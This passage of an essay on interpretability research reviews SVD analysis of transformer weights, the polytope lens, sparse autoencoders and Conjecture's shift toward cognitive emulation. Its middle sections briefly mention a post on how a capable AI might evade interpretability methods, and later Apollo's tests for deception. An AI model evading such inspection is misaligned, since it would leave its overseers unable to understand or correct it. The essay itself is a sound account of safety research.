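Researchers can run the model on a text and see which directions make large contributions. In head 6 of layer 9, for example, Ahmad and colleagues found a direction on which names scored +3.52 on average and actions such as "went" and "gave" scored −4.44. They labelled the direction based on its scores on actual prompts.

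In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) asked when such directions should match features. They trained a small model that stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and rewarded its attention head for attending when one particular feature was in the first token and another was in the second. After training, the leading pair of singular directions matched these two features. The two features had also become perpendicular to all the others, which reduced interference. The result held with 100 features in 50 dimensions, when the head had to detect 20 pairs.

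This weakens the objection from superposition. A model may store far more features than it has dimensions, while the few that one head uses become perpendicular during training. Franco and colleagues proved that singular directions match features exactly if the features are evenly spread and the head uses only one pair of them. If a head needs more pairs than it has dimensions, some features must share directions, but most singular directions in the small model still matched a feature.

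Nobody can look up the true features of a real language model, so the researchers tested whether a few singular directions account for most of a head's preference for one token over the rest, as they should if the directions match features. In Pythia-160M, on an indirect object prompt, one to four of a head's 64 directions were typically enough. The numbers were also small for most of the heads they tested in GPT-2, though some heads spread their scores more widely. These small numbers partly answer Millidge's concession, since a head that worked along broad mixtures would have spread its score over many directions. The largest contributions often came from directions with some of the smallest singular values.

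In a control that the 2022 post lacked, Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, and the concentration disappeared. Low rank and uneven singular values therefore cannot explain the result. But the rotation also changes the matrix, so the control does not test other ways of decomposing the original one.

The same approach can trace signals between heads. *Talking Heads* (2024), by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, cites the Conjecture post as earlier work. According to Franco and colleagues, it found that heads in different layers communicate through small subspaces defined by singular vectors. Tracing these signals may not require the individual directions. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* ignores the singular values and compares the whole 64-dimensional subspaces that heads read from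 and write to. On GPT-2 small, this comparison recovered the known connections for indirect object identification more clearly than an older score that gives strong directions more weight.

### Other ways to divide the weights

For MLP layers, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* treats one vector of each singular term as a detector of input patterns and the other as the effect on the output, then measures how much each term contributes directly to a prediction. Across the GPT-2 family, this identified the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as sparse autoencoders. The method's other advantage is fidelity to the weights, because the singular terms add up to the original matrix, but the contributions of individual neurons do too. Neither advantage shows that singular directions match the model's features better than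 the directions a sparse autoencoder learns.

Manvi and Tajreen argue that factoring the whole matrix is a mistake. They cut it into blocks of columns, factor each block, and measure what share of the layer's output lies along each direction. In the MLP output matrix of layer 12, the average share was 0.122 for their directions and 0.015 for the same number of ordinary singular directions.

This comparison is unfair to the ordinary SVD. Its directions are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 1. The default settings give 36 directions, so the average share cannot exceed 0.028. The ordinary SVD's average is 0.015, so together its directions cover more than half of the output. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same output can be counted several times. At 0.122 each, 36 of them would add up to 4.4 times the total.

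Every factorization of a single MLP matrix also leaves out the nonlinear function between W_in and W_out, which keeps the effects of two singular directions of W_in from simply adding up. Bilinear MLPs, the subject of a 2025 ICLR paper, avoid this problem by multiplying the results of two linear maps instead. Each output of the layer is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs. A matrix can represent that sum exactly, and researchers can factor the matrix without running the model. GPT-2 has no bilinear layers, so they make weight analysis easier only for models built or retrained with them.

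## How Conjecture moved away from interpretability

Conjecture published interpretability research for about a year. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022 with venture capital, and Millidge joined as head of research that September. He managed four researchers and two interns, who worked mainly on the internals of language models. The last interpretability post on Conjecture's list of articles is from May 2023, the month Millidge left.

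### Regions instead of directions

Two months before the SVD post, much the same team had argued in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) that directions are not the basic units of a network. Their first reason was that some directions must be polysemantic if a network stores features in superposition. Their second was that making an activation larger, without changing its direction, can change its meaning in later layers.

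An example with two neurons shows the second problem. Suppose they compute max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). An input of 0.8 produces the outputs (0.8, 0). Doubling the input switches on the second neuron and produces (1.6, 0.6), which points in a different direction. In a linear network, doubling the input would double both outputs, giving (1.6, 0). Black and colleagues found the same effect in an image classifier. When they scaled up the hidden activations from a picture of a cougar, the network labelled it a cheetah.

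"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposed polytopes, regions with flat sides, as the basic units of neural networks. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of inputs in two and is active on only one side of the boundary. Together, the neurons cut the space into many regions. Within a region the same neurons are always active, so the network acts there as a single linear map plus a constant, and directions keep their meaning, though they may lose it across a boundary. In tests on image classifiers and language models, Black and colleagues could pick out regions with a single meaning, and found that the density of boundaries reflected changes of meaning. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and they admitted that regions are much harder to reason about than directions.

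The SVD post went back to analysing directions, and a reader asked how it fitted with the polytope paper. Millidge answered that it didn't really fit, because the SVD work assumed a purely linear picture. He said the team was not "wedded to any specific viewpoint" and was trying several. The polytope paper had already allowed for some directions having a clear meaning, so the change was smaller than it looks.

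### The November retrospective

On 23 November 2022, Leahy, Black and colleagues published a retrospective on Conjecture's first eight months. They wrote that the company's research "has not revealed new methods that make neural networks more interpretable". The SVD post came out five days later, so this statement may not be a judgment of that result. Black co-wrote both and presumably knew the result by then, but the retrospective's discussion of interpretability covers only earlier publications: the polytope paper, a July post on how a capable AI might evade interpretability methods, and an overview of the field.

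Leahy and colleagues measured progress by what a finding newly allowed researchers to do, and judged the practical value of polytopes "negligible". The SVD post was more useful by that measure because it let readers search a model's weights for a concept and delete single directions, although the published evidence for deletion came from one prompt.

Conjecture also said in the retrospective that its interpretability team had learned more in the previous two months than in the first six, and that it would publish several results within about a month. The SVD post was probably one of them. The company said it had spent too long polishing its work, partly to impress funders, and now planned to publish "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff more often". Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside the company, strongly agreed. He thought the field was full of small findings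 that took a day's work and deserved a rough post. One reader found even the SVD post too polished and asked for shorter ones, which Millidge promised. The plan to publish rougher work may explain why the SVD post lacks some obvious comparisons, such as a count of readable neurons.

At this point Conjecture had not decided to give up interpretability and was drafting a research agenda that would combine it with work on language models, epistemology and research tools.

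### Sparse autoencoders

On 13 December, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, presented a method that can find more features than a layer has dimensions, which the SVD cannot do. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c, most of them zero, and rebuilds x from them:

c = max(0, Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Dc

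The columns of D are the learned directions, each of length one. In outline, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cⱼ

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the coefficients, so the autoencoder does best by using few directions at a time.

An autoencoder might rebuild the data well from the wrong directions, so the researchers tested it on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They used random directions as features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and added up a few of them to make each data point. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true feature, they found the learned direction with the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities. The autoencoder recovered the true features over an almost tenfold range of α. It still recovered them almost completely when it had eight times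 as many directions as there were features.

The results on a real model were inconclusive. The team trained a small six-layer language model on Wikipedia and applied the method to its MLP activations. With no known features to compare against, they relied on indirect signs that had worked on the artificial data. For example, autoencoders of different sizes should find the same directions if those directions are real, but on the language model they often found different ones.

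The report also gave a very tentative estimate that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream held more than 100,000 features. If so, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training the models themselves. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge warned that the work might never help with the most capable models, and said that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive.

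Sharkey, Braun and Millidge continued with sparse coding for a while on a much smaller scale. In April 2023 they released slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, on work done mainly in January and February. They had found little time for the project since December. In a language model with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions, the results looked much more like those on artificial data.

### Cognitive emulation

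Conjecture announced its new "primary safety proposal" in *Cognitive Emulation* on 25 February 2023, four days after publishing another interpretability post. It proposed building AI systems that reason in steps people can follow and whose abilities have predictable limits. Such a system would be good at chess for the same reasons people are. The company called computation that works without anyone understanding how "Magic". Designers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where it was.

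Interpretability researchers try to understand networks that training has already made opaque, whereas cognitive emulation would avoid most of that opacity from the start. The proposal describes existing networks as "black boxes that develop internal algorithms we have no insight into". Taken literally, this would dismiss every interpretability result, including Conjecture's own, but the remark was made in passing, and the proposal discusses no particular interpretability method. The company withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build more powerful AI.

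One more interpretability project came out after the announcement. In *Input Swap Graphs*, Variengien (2023) studied what a model component does by replacing its output with the output it would have produced on a different prompt. *Input Swap Graphs* extended the existing analysis of indirect object identification from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B and GPT-Neo-2.7B. Variengien thanked Millidge for his feedback. The post appeared on Conjecture's website on 16 May, and the later posts listed there cover AI policy, surveys and alignment debates.

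### The dispute over research quality

In June 2023 two anonymous authors, one of them a technical AI safety researcher, published a long critique of Conjecture in the series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023). They argued that all of its public research together would fall short of the standard for a workshop paper. They also said that the evidence was often cherry-picked, and that much of the work consisted of isolated observations that Conjecture had neither built on nor tested properly in other settings.

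The critics examined the polytope paper and a popular post on language models as simulators, but mentioned the SVD post only in a list of the company's outputs. Their complaints partly apply to the SVD post, since its attention-head examples were selected and Conjecture itself did not follow up on the result. But Millidge and Black also sampled every MLP layer and reported their failures.

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a hit piece that dwelt on outdated strategies. But they agreed that their research output "has been weak", and pointed out that they had already said so in the retrospective. We can infer little about the SVD result from this concession, because they were describing the company's research in general and the retrospective was written before the SVD post.

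Marius Hobbhahn defended the research. He argued that it was unfair to hold preliminary findings to the standard of conference papers, and that a lab looking for rare big successes would have many failures. He also said the SVD and sparse coding posts had led several independent researchers he knew to change their research direction. He ranked the posts below the best-known interpretability work of the time, but noted that they had taken about three people two weeks.

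Hobbhahn had never worked at Conjecture and said he had no personal stake in defending it. But two weeks earlier, *Announcing Apollo Research* (Hobbhahn, Millidge and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a new organization he led, whose starting team included Millidge, Sharkey and Dan Braun, so he was praising the work of his new colleagues. The critics welcomed the information and asked what the redirected researchers had produced, but his reply named no examples. Another commenter, who knew some of Conjecture's founders, thought that only a few of its posts, such as the polytope paper and the July post on evading interpretability, had reached the expected level.

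There is better evidence than Hobbhahn's recollection for the influence of Conjecture's work on sparse autoencoders. In June 2023, *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* confirmed the result on artificial data with new, public code, and mentioned two further replications, one by a researcher at Anthropic. The evidence for the SVD post's influence is the handful of later papers that cite it.

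### Why the company changed course

Leahy (2024), in *Conjecture*, reviewed the company's first two years. He listed interpretability among the many approaches it had tried, and wrote that "after many months of dead ends" it had found cognitive emulation. He did not say which approaches were dead ends or why. Neither his review, the announcement of cognitive emulation, nor the reply to the critics mentions the SVD result.

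Leahy dated the first ideas for cognitive emulation to the late summer of 2022. If he remembered correctly, they came about three months before the SVD post, so they cannot have been a response to any failure of that result. The company had not necessarily decided to drop interpretability by then. Its November plans still included it, and Leahy wrote that the ideas only became clearer around the turn of the year. He was also writing a year and a half later, in a post that sought business partners for the new program.

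Money probably influenced the decision. Conjecture said in its retrospective that alignment funding was too scarce to support its plans, so it would concentrate on one agenda instead of several. One of its investors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier that month. Conjecture was also setting up a product arm, which it said would not take resources from research. The anonymous critics reported that the company had largely failed to raise money from investors close to the effective altruism movement, and that this pushed it further towards venture capital. By 2024 Leahy was presenting cognitive emulation as "the AI businesses actually want to buy". A program that could attract customers as well as reduce risk had a clear advantage over studying GPT-2's weights. However, Conjecture gave only safety reasons in its 2023 announcement, so the commercial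 case may have come later.

The company also set a very high standard. In its retrospective, it said it wanted results that would make people say "woah, that really works", because it expected dangerous AI soon. A sound but modest finding could fall short of that. The closest thing to a technical objection in Conjecture's interpretability research is a warning in the sparse autoencoder report about the compute required, which doesn't apply to the SVD because it takes little compute.

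These explanations are compatible. Most likely, Conjecture could not afford to pursue both interpretability and another program, and its leaders had come to prefer the other program before anyone had tested the SVD result thoroughly. The decision is therefore only weak evidence against the result, though it suggests that the leaders did not expect the result to lead quickly to a way of making advanced AI safe.

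Conjecture published a roadmap for "cognitive software" in December 2024, but cognitive emulation is no longer Leahy's main work. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

### Where the people and ideas went

The anonymous critics wrote that many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the change of direction. Those who went to Apollo worked on both interpretability and behavioral tests for deception. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought interpretability was not yet ready for use on the most advanced models, but they planned to continue an existing approach to superposition and try a new one.

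Beren Millidge stayed at Apollo only until July 2023, when he co-founded the AI company Zyphra. He still leads its technical teams. His 2024 papers from Zyphra are mostly about building language models, including new architectures and training data, rather than interpreting them.

He still held the assumption behind the SVD post. In the discussion under it, he agreed that the method could not find nonlinear representations, but argued that most of the transformer looks fairly linear. In a 2023 essay he suggested that deep learning models in general might be almost linear. This view is more favorable to the SVD method than the view in the polytope paper, which he had also co-written.

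Sharkey continued to work on sparse autoencoders. He supervised the work that became *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), while a team at Anthropic developed the method in parallel. The Anthropic team applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with up to 256 times as many features as neurons. Sharkey later guessed that the Conjecture report had sped up this research by 0.1 to 4 months, which he thought partly justified the policy of publishing early. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* cites the report first among its sources on sparse autoencoders, which it calls the most successful tools of their kind so far.

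Sharkey also listed mistakes and limitations. He regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features, because many readers had taken it too seriously, and suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders on the language model for long enough. The penalty on coefficients also makes them too small. Another researcher illustrated this in a reply with an autoencoder that has to reproduce the number 2 but minimizes (x − 2)² + x, which is lowest at x = 1.5.

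A deeper limitation is that the directions an autoencoder finds separate the activations well but are not necessarily the units the network computes with. Sharkey thought the learned features were probably too fine-grained and that they did not show how features interact.

Sharkey later returned to studying weights. In 2025, he was at the interpretability company Goodfire, having moved from Apollo, and was working on parameter decomposition, which he was still pursuing in May 2026. This method splits a network's weights into parts that add up to the original, as the terms of an SVD do. Researchers look for a split in which the network needs only a few parts for any given input. The parts do not have to be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the rank of a matrix allows, so the method avoids two of the SVD's main restrictions. Unlike an SVD, it requires researchers to run the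 model on data and train the decomposition.
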